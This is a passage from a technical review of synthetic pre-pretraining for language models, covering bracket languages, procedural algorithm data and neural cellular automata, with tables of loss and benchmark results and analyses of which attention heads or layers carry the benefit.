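Li and colleagues also compared this method with predictions based only on how they had trained each model. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for picking out the nesting models, where 0.5 is chance.

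| Predictor | Familiar training settings | Unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that distinguish negative depths | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The researchers did not need to look inside a model when they had earlier models with the same depth and weight decay to learn from. Without those earlier models, attention was the better guide.

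A head whose attention predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule does not necessarily help the model follow it. Li and colleagues retested the models with all heads forced to attend equally to every position. Models with heads that had attended mostly to positions with negative depth on the new strings then accepted more of those strings, as expected if the heads supported the nesting rule. Models with heads that had attended mostly to other positions rejected more of them, so those attention patterns had made the models less likely to follow the rule.

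The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 models that turn English statements into questions. The correct rule turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". Having a head that attended to the main auxiliary in unambiguous sentences predicted fairly well that a model would follow the correct rule, as 76% of the models with such a head did, but ablating these heads changed almost nothing.

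In both experiments, the researchers knew the candidate rules and could compare many similar models. Neither is usually possible with a large language model.

### Which bracket language should help with text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used brackets as training data in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* to find out which properties make a formal language useful for pre-pretraining.

Linguists rank formal languages in the Chomsky hierarchy by how powerful a grammar must be to generate them. *k*-Dyck is context-free, so a program with a single stack can recognise it. *k*-Shuffle Dyck is context-sensitive and needs a more powerful grammar. Most of the syntax of natural languages is context-free, but a few constructions, such as some in Swiss German, contain links that cross like the brackets in `([)]`. Earlier work had found that context-sensitive languages transfer best to natural language.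 However, every level of the hierarchy includes languages that transformers cannot recognise, so Hu and colleagues added a condition about what transformers can learn.

They based this condition on C-RASP, or Counting-RASP, a restricted version of the RASP programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, and it can compare such counts. Each condition may refer to only one position. If # stands for "the number of positions so far where", the program for 1-Dyck is

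#[opening] = #[closing] and #[#[closing] > #[opening]] = 0.

The first part requires the string to have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. For *k*-Shuffle Dyck, the program repeats both checks for each bracket type.

*k*-Dyck has no C-RASP program when there are two or more types of bracket. Suppose a string starts with 20 opening brackets, each round or square, and the next 20 must close them. There are 2²⁰ (over a million) possible first halves, and each needs a different second half. The number of round brackets in the first half has only 21 possible values, so it isn't enough to determine the second half. A program can keep more elaborate counts, but the information they carry grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. The copy language, in which every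 string is two identical halves, such as 123123, has no C-RASP program for the same reason.

Hu and colleagues chose C-RASP because it has successfully predicted which tasks transformers can still do on longer inputs, which suggests that transformers learn such tasks robustly. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the theoretical guarantee in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) assumes an idealised learning process, but experiments support it. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers stayed accurate on longer strings from languages with C-RASP programs, while accuracy collapsed on the others. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no other known account predicts length generalization as well,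 but there is no general way to compute how long the training strings must be to achieve it.

Hu and colleagues hypothesized that a useful language should be hierarchically structured and have a C-RASP program. *k*-Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions and is also context-sensitive.

### Brackets compared with other training data

They tested the hypothesis on models with 160 million parameters, which they trained first on the artificial data and then on about 665 million tokens of web text. The *k*-Dyck and *k*-Shuffle Dyck strings had 64 bracket types. At each step, the generator for *k*-Shuffle Dyck opened a random bracket or closed an open one with equal probability, except that it had to open one at depth 0 and close one at depth 16.

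Several controls ruled out simpler explanations for an improvement. Training first on random strings tested whether any first phase would help, whatever its content. Training first on web text that the model did not see again tested whether ordinary text would help as much. Training first on the copy language tested whether crossing links were enough without hierarchy.

The table gives results for each formal language at its best first-phase length, and for random strings and web text at 500 steps (about 33 million tokens). In the grammar test, the model had to give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain". In the retrieval test, it read passages that repeat a list of words. Lower is better for both losses.

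| First phase | Loss on web text | Grammar | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| *k*-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| Copy language | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
| Web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| Random whole numbers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| Random ones and zeros | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |

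All three bracket languages lowered the loss on web text, while random strings raised it. The copy language improved retrieval but did not lower this loss. Similarly, Sabry and Belz later found that copying exercises strengthened induction heads without noticeably improving the models.

These results support the hypothesis only in part. *k*-Dyck has no C-RASP program, but its loss is within 0.002 of *k*-Shuffle Dyck's, and the reported uncertainty on each figure is about 0.015. It did need twice as many steps to reach that loss. 1-Dyck has both hierarchy and a C-RASP program yet did worse than *k*-Dyck, perhaps because it has only two tokens. The copy language lacks both properties, so its failure could be due to either. The advantage of *k*-Shuffle Dyck is clearest in retrieval, and Jiang and colleagues later found that bracket data also helps models recall a fact hidden in a long text.

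Hu and colleagues also calculated how many tokens of later text training each token in the first phase replaced. The figure was 7.15 for *k*-Shuffle Dyck and 6.65 for web text. A token of web text can hardly contain as much information as 6.65 others like it, so much of the apparent benefit may come from training in two phases, each with its own gradual increase in the learning rate. The fairest way to measure what brackets add is to compare them with web text used in the first phase, and that difference in loss is only 0.013.

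Another control tested whether a model needs the bracket rule or only the local patterns that the rule produces. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of *k*-Shuffle Dyck that matched how often single brackets, pairs or triples occur, but did not follow the rule. Imitations that matched pairs worked better than those that matched only single brackets, and those that matched triples worked better still. None worked as well as the real strings, so the longer-range structure also helped.

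### The one-billion-parameter run and later repeats

Hu and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second model, first trained on about 0.03 billion tokens of *k*-Shuffle Dyck, reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, or about 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text, and the second model also did better on grammar and retrieval.

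The saving is large, but it comes from a single pair of runs and an unusually short training period. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, point out that developers now train on at least 20 tokens per parameter, while this model was trained on fewer than two. They repeated the comparison at smaller scale in six European languages, with three random seeds per setup. For their smallest models on English, seven of the eight combinations of bracket language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) led to savings in all three runs.

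In the other five languages, only 13 of 40 combinations led to gains in every run. Six led to losses in every run, and the remaining 21 led to gains or losses depending on the seed. With one of the two tokenizers, *k*-Dyck usually did better than *k*-Shuffle Dyck, contrary to what the C-RASP condition suggests. *k*-Shuffle Dyck also did not help more in languages with more crossing links between words.

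*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a saving of 29% from *k*-Shuffle Dyck, close to the original figure. An alternative language based on linguistic theory saved just as much, but the model trained on it scored 75.5% on grammar, compared with 75.8% without any pre-pretraining. A model can thus learn faster without ending up better at grammar. Of two larger tests, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gains to long-range retrieval, while *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) concludes that the same computation is better used on text.

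### Testing whether the model reuses its attention heads

To investigate why brackets help, Hu and colleagues tested whether the model still relies on its bracket-trained attention heads after it has learned from text. The test had four steps:

1. They trained a model on *k*-Shuffle Dyck.
2. They searched for the half of its attention heads that best preserved its performance on brackets when they ablated the other half.
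3. They restored all the heads and trained the model on web text.
4. They again kept only the half they had chosen in step 2 and measured performance on text and grammar.

They replaced each ablated head's output with its average. For comparison, they also kept randomly chosen halves of the heads, and then the heads they had rejected in step 2.

The heads selected on brackets preserved more of the model's performance on text than random halves did, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. The unselected heads performed poorly on their own. The model therefore reuses heads for text that it relied on for brackets, but it also relies on others, because no half matched the full model. Keeping only the selected heads hurt judgments about word forms more than judgments about syntax and meaning.

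Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the selected heads to represent the hierarchical structure of language. The test does not establish that, because it measures how much the heads matter, not what they compute. *k*-Shuffle Dyck also does not require a model to match brackets. In `([(])`, the last bracket could close either `(`, and the generator chooses only which type to close. To predict its strings as well as possible, a model needs to know which types are open and whether the total depth has reached 0 or 16. It can work that out by counting, without matching any brackets.

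On text, the reused heads might count, retrieve earlier tokens or do something else. Some may matter only because they became influential early in training. The researchers could have checked this by repeating the test on a model first trained on web text, but they report it only for *k*-Shuffle Dyck. A different kind of artificial data offers a hint about what the heads do. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that models trained on such data had 22 times as many heads that match earlier patterns, similar to induction heads, as untrained models.

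### Different questions about the same strings

Researchers who want to explain a model can hold its accuracy fixed and study what still varies. Wen and colleagues compared models that all predicted brackets well, and Li and colleagues chose training data that two different rules fit equally well. Hu and colleagues instead used brackets as training data to improve performance on text. Models that trained on *k*-Shuffle Dyck for more than 500 steps later did worse on text.

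The two uses also need different amounts of evidence. A single model that solves *k*-Dyck with uniform attention disproves the claim that transformers must attend like a stack. Showing that training on brackets usually reduces the amount of text a model needs takes repeated runs, because results may differ between seeds. Such repetition takes little compute in explanatory work. Li and colleagues, for example, trained all their bracket classifiers in about 25 hours on a single modern graphics processor. It takes much more when each run involves pretraining a language model.

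Hu and colleagues' pruning test borrows a method from explanatory research, and they could extend it with other methods from that research. Because the depth of every bracket type is known, they could probe the reused heads for those depths before and after text training, then patch in different depths to see whether the model's predictions about text change. Li and colleagues' results suggest running these tests on both kinds of data, since an ablation that has little effect on one can change a model's behaviour on the other.

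## Simple algorithms and cellular automata as training data before text

Bracket strings, like natural language, have nested structure. Researchers have also trained models on data with a less obvious connection to language, such as random lists with the duplicates removed, or patterns that change step by step on a grid of cells. Training on these data can also make a model better at text and code, and several groups have investigated what the model learns from them.

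### Removing duplicates instead of reading text

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining a model can get from artificial data alone. They trained T5-Small, an encoder-decoder transformer with 60 million parameters, on an artificial task and then fine-tuned it directly on six real datasets. Two of the datasets involved turning questions into formal queries. The other four involved summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java code into C#, and predicting which chemicals could produce a given compound.

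For each dataset they calculated

benefit = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀),

where *s* is the model's score after the artificial task, *s*₀ its score when fine-tuning starts from random weights, and *s*₁ its score after ordinary pretraining on web text. They then averaged the six results.

Pretraining on LIME, a set of symbol-substitution tasks that was the best existing artificial data, gave 67% of the benefit of pretraining on text. A much simpler task, Set, gave 65%. In Set, the model repeats its input but leaves out any token it has already written, so a a c b a b becomes a c b. Copying the input gave 46%, about the same as balanced brackets at 49%.

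Training on Wikipedia for the same 10,000 steps achieved 77%, however, so Set was not a more efficient way to train a model. Text also worked better than the artificial tasks for translating code and predicting chemicals, although neither is a natural-language task.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the model needed what it had learned from Set, or only weights of a suitable size. They filled each table of weights in a new network with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the corresponding table in the Set-trained model. This removed every learned pattern but still achieved, on average, 39% of the benefit of pretraining on text, or three fifths of what Set achieved. The figure varied widely by task. It was between 62% and 68% for summarising and the two query datasets, about 25% for questions about a passage, and slightly below zero for the chemistry task.

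Before each attention step, T5 multiplies the activations by learned scaling factors that all start at 1. Starting them all at a single lower value, with everything else left at its default, also helped, achieving 21% on average. The defaults were evidently a poor starting point for small datasets, and part of the apparent benefit of the artificial tasks came from correcting them.

### Five short algorithms

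More recent work trains models on artificial data before ordinary pretraining rather than replacing pretraining with it. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on very small models in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, and a later paper by Jiang and colleagues extended it to language, code and mathematics. The two papers come from the same group and share many results, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

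They train each model on one type of procedural data, including these:

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Set | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
| Sort | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P | 2 1 |
| Rule 110 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 |

In Stack, P removes the number added last, and the model lists what is left, starting with the latest.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 only if both its neighbours are 1. This simple rule can in principle carry out any computation if the row is long enough.

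The researchers trained transformers with two layers and only 16 numbers per position on each type of data, then fine-tuned them on other algorithmic tasks to see which skills each type improves. The needle-in-a-haystack task is associative recall with 30 key-value pairs. In reversed addition, the numbers are written with the last digit first, so the model can carry digits in the direction it writes. Multiplication needed a somewhat larger model.

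| Task | Accuracy with no first phase | Best accuracy with a first phase | Data in that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 11.3% | 98.3% | Dyck, 4 bracket types |
| Addition, 5 digits | 59.1% | 87.8% | Dyck, 16 bracket types |
| Reversed addition, 10 digits | 76.4% | 91.1% | Rule 110 |
| Multiplication, 5 digits | 42.7% | 63.5% | Union |
| Sorting 10 numbers | 82.7% | 98.7% | Dyck, 8 bracket types |

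No single type of data was best for every task, and many hurt performance. After training on Union, which was best for multiplication, the models sorted with only 17% accuracy. Four-type Dyck, which was best for needle-in-a-haystack, lowered sorting accuracy to 56%.

The table shows the best of up to 13 types of data for each task, which favours lucky results. That can't explain the jump in needle-in-a-haystack, but the improvement in reversed addition is less certain, because the 15-point gain is smaller than the 23-point standard deviation in accuracy across models with no first phase.

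The researchers also shuffled the tokens within each procedural sequence, which kept the frequency of every token but removed the order produced by the rule. Needle-in-a-haystack accuracy fell to 10.3%, and the other gains disappeared too, apart from a small difference in multiplication. The models therefore benefited from the rule, not just from extra training steps or familiarity with certain tokens.

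### Less text, code and mathematics for the same loss

Jiang and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style models with about 124 million parameters on larger datasets. With 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, a model needed only 55% of the original 655 million tokens of web text to reach the same loss. With the same amount of procedural data, a model trained on code needed 67% of the original 1 billion tokens. For a collection of mathematics problems, 10.4 million procedural tokens let a model reach the same loss with 86% of the original 1.6 billion tokens.

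Longer procedural training did not reliably help more. Some mixtures of two types of procedural data, Set and Union, worked better than either alone.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters also benefited. After 82 million tokens of Union, it needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code. When it trained on all the web text, its perplexity fell from 28.8 to 27.3, and its accuracy on a grammar test rose from 73.2% to 75.5%. Smaller models improved slightly on other tests. For example, accuracy on easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

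These training runs were short. Both the small and the large text models saw about five tokens of web text per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or more. An early advantage can shrink as training continues, so the savings may be smaller in a full run. Jiang and colleagues list this low ratio of data to parameters as a limitation.

### Transferring part of a trained model

The researchers used selective weight transfer to locate the useful weights. After the procedural phase, they kept the trained weights in either the attention layers or the MLP layers and replaced the rest with random ones. They then trained the whole model on the next task. If the model still does well, the layers they kept must contain something useful.

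The table shows accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack, which was 11.3% with no first phase.

| First phase | All weights | Attention only | MLP only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Stack | 55.2% | 98.9% | 7.1% |
| Set | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Dyck, 4 bracket types | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

Training a model to copy its input made its attention layers very useful for recall, but its other weights interfered. Results for Set varied widely across ten runs. The average was 18.9% and the standard deviation was 26.6 points, which would fit one run learning the task almost perfectly and nine failing.

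Dyck shows the opposite pattern, because neither the attention layers nor the MLP layers were enough on their own. They may have to work together. The Dyck model may also have relied on the token and position embeddings, which can carry over when all the weights are transferred.

The researchers also combined the attention layers of a model trained on Set with the MLP layers of a model trained on Rule 110, then trained the combined model further on each task.

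| Starting weights | Needle-in-a-haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Attention from Set | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| MLP from Rule 110 | 8.7% | 63.1% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| Both | 94.4% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 99.4% |

On their own, the MLP layers from Rule 110 were on average no better than random ones. Combining them with the attention layers from Set seems to have fixed the weakness in reversed addition. However, results on that task varied widely between runs, and the combination's score of 82.9% is not clearly better than the result of starting from random weights.

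The best layers to keep for real data depended on the type of data. Attention layers helped most with Java code without comments. MLP layers helped most with natural language, and keeping only those reduced the web text needed to 42%, compared with 55% for keeping all the weights. Keeping all the weights worked best for code with comments and for math word problems.

### From a grid of cells to tokens

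Set and Sort each use one rule throughout. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) instead gave every training sequence a rule of its own. They generated each sequence as follows:

1. They filled a 12-by-12 grid at random, with one of ten possible states in each cell. The grid has no edges, because opposite sides connect.

2. They created a small neural network with random weights, which they never trained. It looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and chooses the cell's next state, almost without randomness. The same network updates every cell.

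3. They ran the automaton for many steps and saved the grid after each one.

4. They compressed the result with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size. This removed automata that froze or repeated themselves, because such patterns compress very well.

5. They cut each grid into 36 patches of 2 by 2 cells and turned each patch into a token. Four cells with ten states each give 10⁴ possible patches, so the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens. With a marker at the start and end, a grid takes up 38 tokens, and a sequence of 1,024 tokens covers about 27 steps.

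The model reads these tokens in order and predicts the next one. The random network is new to the model, so it has to infer the rule from the earlier grids in the sequence. Generating the whole dataset takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

### What the automata improved

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million automata tokens, then on text, mathematics or code. The table gives the final perplexity of their 1.6-billion-parameter models. The Dyck and web-text phases used the same number of tokens as the automata phase.

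| Later training data | No first phase | Automata | Dyck | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

The automata gave the lowest perplexity in every case, but on code it was only slightly lower than with Dyck. The main result comes from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without the automata, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times faster, counting the automata tokens. This run used about 33 tokens per parameter, which is closer to normal practice than the runs of Jiang and colleagues.

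A first phase of training on web text had almost no effect, perhaps because the researchers replaced the embeddings afterwards, which discards much of what a model has learned about words. So they also tried a first phase of 1.6 billion tokens of text and kept the embeddings. The model trained first on automata still had about 5% lower perplexity than that model.

The gains on benchmarks were mostly small. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 3.8% to 4.4% with one attempt per problem, and the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On one programming test, the difference from the model without a first phase was not statistically significant. On a collection of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but was slightly lower with one. The model may simply have varied its answers more, which raises the chance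 that at least one is correct.

The best complexity for the automaton data depended on what the model was trained on next. Models later trained on web text did best with the least compressible automaton data, while those later trained on code did best with data that gzip reduced to 30–40% of its original size. The code itself compressed to 32%, and web text compresses to 60–70%. Matching the complexity of the artificial data to that of the real data is a plausible strategy, but a comparison of only two kinds of data is limited evidence for it.

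### How much of the benefit is weight scale

Wu and colleagues found that the typical size of the weights accounted for most of the benefit of training on Set. Lee and colleagues ran a similar test on a model with 400 million parameters and found almost no such effect. Perplexity on web text was 17.83 with ordinary random weights and 16.32 after training on automata. Random weights that matched only the statistics of the automata-trained model's weights reduced perplexity to 17.77, about 4% of the improvement from training on automata.

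The length of the later training may explain much of this difference. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets, one with only 2,700 examples, so a model that started with badly scaled weights had little chance to correct them. They also found that LIME's advantage over random weights in summarising shrank from 14.3 points to 2.5 with ten times as many training examples. Lee and colleagues trained on billions of tokens and tuned the learning rate for every method.

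Jiang and colleagues tested the same explanation by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 17.2% on needle-in-a-haystack and from 87.8% to 61.0% on addition, close to the results for random weights. On sorting, it fell only from 98.7% to 94.2%, compared with 82.7% for random weights, so the shuffled weights kept about 70% of the gain over random weights.

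They conclude from these results that a simple change of scale cannot explain the benefits. That is convincing for recall and addition, but they report the shuffling test only for algorithmic tasks. Shinnick and colleagues' earlier paper included a small language-modelling task, where shuffled weights kept part of the benefit, as they did for sorting. Some of the saving on web text could therefore still come from scale. The control by Lee and colleagues makes this less likely for automata, but nobody has run it for Union or Set on a large text dataset.

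The scale of weights that are not carried over from the procedural phase may also matter. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that a 5.4% advantage from automata data disappeared when the initial scale of the token embeddings was changed.

Another simple explanation, sharper attention, is incomplete. After procedural training, some attention heads concentrate on a few positions instead of spreading their attention widely. Jiang and colleagues found that transferring only the three sharpest of a model's eight heads preserved the benefit of transferring all eight. But when they forced three heads in a new model to be equally sharp, that model did much worse on the needle-in-a-haystack task. The heads also have to attend to the right positions.

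### Attention layers or MLP layers for language

Jiang and colleagues found that MLP layers carry most of the benefit for natural language, whereas Lee and colleagues found that attention layers do. When Lee's group replaced the attention weights of an automata-trained model with random ones, its later performance on both web text and code fell more than when they replaced any other part. Replacing the MLP weights improved performance on web text.

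Lee and colleagues cite the earlier paper by Shinnick and colleagues as agreeing with them, but the two papers disagree about natural language. They agree about algorithmic tasks, where attention layers were usually the most useful. Jiang and colleagues also found that attention matters most for pure code.

The training data may explain this difference. Union, Set and Sort use short sequences, and each task's rule never changes, so a model can build the rule into its weights. With automata, the rule changes from one sequence to the next. The model can find it only by comparing positions in the context, which requires attention. Its MLP layers may adapt to the 10,000 kinds of patch, which have no use in text.

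The tests also differ. Jiang and colleagues kept one type of layer and replaced the rest, while Lee and colleagues replaced chosen parts and kept the others. These procedures can give different answers even for the same model. In the Dyck model, neither type of layer alone was enough for the needle-in-a-haystack task, so keeping one type at a time would make both look useless, while removing one type at a time might show that both are essential.

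Model size and the amount of text also varied. Running both tests on the same model, once after training on Union and once after training on automata, would show whether the data or the method causes the disagreement.

### From useful weights to an algorithm

Selective transfer and weight shuffling show where a model stores something useful and that the arrangement of the weights matters. They do not identify the algorithm the model has learned. Researchers have described what each part of a small transformer computes when it does modular addition, but no comparable account exists for any of these models.

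Dyck's effect on recall has not been fully explained. Shinnick and colleagues suggest that matching nested brackets teaches a model to recall earlier tokens, but they could not explain why *k*-Shuffle Dyck has no similar effect. Part of the reason may be that *k*-Shuffle Dyck requires only counting. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *k*-Shuffle Dyck improved retrieval more than *k*-Dyck did in Hu and colleagues' models, which were later trained on text. Activation patching on the small models could show how they find the value to recall and whether they use the same attention heads to match brackets.

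The most specific evidence so far is that the number of heads resembling induction heads rose 22-fold after training on automata. Lee and colleagues counted these heads using repeated random sequences, with a threshold that about 1% of heads in untrained models would pass. But they did not test whether these heads cause the improvement on text, and ordinary text also produces induction heads.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to write the useful structure directly into a model's initial weights and skip the synthetic training phase, since a few lines of code can generate any of these datasets. Lee and colleagues tried an existing formula for setting initial weights to imitate attention patterns in trained models, but it only lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 17.81. *Procedural Core* (2026) trains a small auxiliary model that reuses the same weights in several layers, then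 copies those weights into a larger model before ordinary training. This lowered perplexity by about 4% on both text and code in a model with 124 million parameters, although the copied weights still come from training rather than a known algorithm.

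## Two larger tests of synthetic pre-pretraining that disagree

Most of the evidence for pre-pretraining on brackets, automata or simple algorithms comes from small models or short training runs. Two groups published larger tests in September and October 2026. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the benefit persists in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues found that synthetic data never beat ordinary text when both drew on the same compute budget.

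### Benchmark gains in models with up to 7 billion parameters

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each of four text mixtures. C4 is entirely web text. Marin, SmolLM3 and OLMo3 add code and mathematics, and OLMo3 also contains many academic papers. Some models first trained for 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, on *k*-Shuffle Dyck. As a control, others first trained for 500 steps on text that did not appear again. The researchers scored the models on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense, and averaged the scores over the second half of training.

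*k*-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score by at least 0.6 points in nine of the twelve combinations of model size and mixture, with a mean gain of 1.6 points in those nine. The gain averaged 0.8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, so it did not shrink in larger models. An extra phase of training on text changed the average score by less than half a point at every size.

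The smallest models gained only 0.3 points on C4, and there was no benefit on OLMo3 at 1 or 3 billion parameters. The researchers could not explain why OLMo3 differs. When they raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, which lowered its share of web text to OLMo3's level, the gain stayed at about 2 points. It fell to 0.2 points when they removed all web text. But the benchmarks are in English prose, so they are a poor test of a model trained only on code and mathematics.

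The longest runs trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of C4 or Marin, and 7-billion-parameter models on 75.5 billion tokens of Marin. The models that started with brackets scored higher in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 1.0, 1.3 and 0.6 points in the three settings. The reported saving of at least 21 billion tokens comes from the 3-billion-parameter models on Marin, where the bracket model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text and the other scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The bracket model had a similar lead earlier in training, scoring 61.3 after 42 billion tokens, while the other scored 60.8 after 63 billion. On C4, the bracket model scored 55.2 after 63 billion tokens and the other scored 55.9 after 84 billion, so the saving was less than 21 billion.

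### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues suggested that brackets help because they teach a model hierarchical structure, which it reuses for grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of this. They call a gain stable if it is larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints. *k*-Shuffle Dyck produced a stable gain in the benchmark average in ten of the twelve combinations, but in the grammar score in only one. At the end of the 100-billion-token run on C4, the bracket model was 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks and 15.5 points behind on grammar.

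Grammar scores also fluctuated widely during training. For the smallest model on SmolLM3, brackets appeared to add 2.9 points at the last checkpoint, but on average over the second half of training they lowered the score by 0.3. The effect at the last checkpoint and the average effect had opposite signs in half of the combinations. Researchers who measure grammar only at the last checkpoint can therefore easily mistake noise for an effect.

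Retrieval improved more consistently. When a passage repeated a list of words, the bracket models predicted the repetition better in all twelve combinations, and the improvement was stable in seven. They also gained most on benchmarks where the answer depends on earlier text, such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

The researchers then tried other synthetic data at 3 billion parameters. MP-Struct Core is the bracket language from *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, and is based on linguistic theory. The table shows changes relative to training on text alone, averaged over the four mixtures. A negative change in retrieval loss is an improvement.

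| First phase | Benchmarks (points) | Grammar (points) | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Set (removing duplicates) | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that synthetic data help if they train a model to find a specific earlier position. They think the Set task fails because it only requires a model to record which tokens have already appeared.

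This explanation fits the results better than grammar does, but it has gaps. A model can predict *k*-Shuffle Dyck by counting, without finding the partner of any bracket. Better retrieval also did not always lead to better benchmark scores. On OLMo3, automata improved retrieval by 0.093 but lowered the benchmark average by 0.1 points. When the researchers repeated the 3-billion-parameter comparison on Marin with two more random seeds, retrieval became slightly worse in one of them, yet the benchmark gain was the same 1.9 points as in the original run.

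The result for Set is also hard to interpret. On each mixture, its deficit varied by 6 to 9 points between checkpoints, which suggests unstable training or a slow recovery from a bad start. Jiang and colleagues had found Set useful in smaller models.

### Paying for synthetic data out of a fixed budget

Stern and colleagues gave every method the same total training compute, so a model that spends 5% of its budget on brackets has 5% less to spend on text. Their main measure was the loss on held-out web text in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models that split text into tokens differently.

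They tested *k*-Shuffle Dyck, automata, computer code and a new synthetic corpus called DeclRef. Each DeclRef document gives names to random values and later refers back to them, so the model has to retrieve the right value. At each budget, they searched separately for the best model size and learning rates for each method, then trained three models with different seeds.

The table shows the loss for three budgets, measured in arithmetic operations. Lower is better.

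| First phase | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| DeclRef, 1% | 0.9804 | 0.9245 | 0.8772 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
| DeclRef, 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |

Text alone had the lowest loss at every budget, though the differences were small, at most about half a percent. The gap did not appear to shrink as the budgets grew.

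To test whether synthetic data helps more when text is scarce, the researchers limited some models to 100 million tokens of text, with enough computation to train on them several times. Repeating the text still lowered the loss more than any synthetic data did. In the largest test, an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, replacing 1% of the text with automata or brackets did not improve the loss. The average score on 22 benchmarks barely changed, at 0.263 for text alone, 0.264 with automata and 0.262 with brackets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

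DeclRef is close to what Yamaguchi and colleagues recommend, since it targets retrieval directly. At the smallest budget, using 5% of the computation for DeclRef raised the benchmark average from 0.088 to 0.108. But a first phase of ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so the gain may not have come from retrieval practice.

### How new starting values closed the gap

Stern and colleagues also reran an experiment from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, in which Lee, Han and colleagues had reported 8.6% lower perplexity for a 400-million-parameter model. Stern's group used the original code and found 5.4% lower perplexity. They attribute the difference to details missing from the original description, such as the exact shape of the model.

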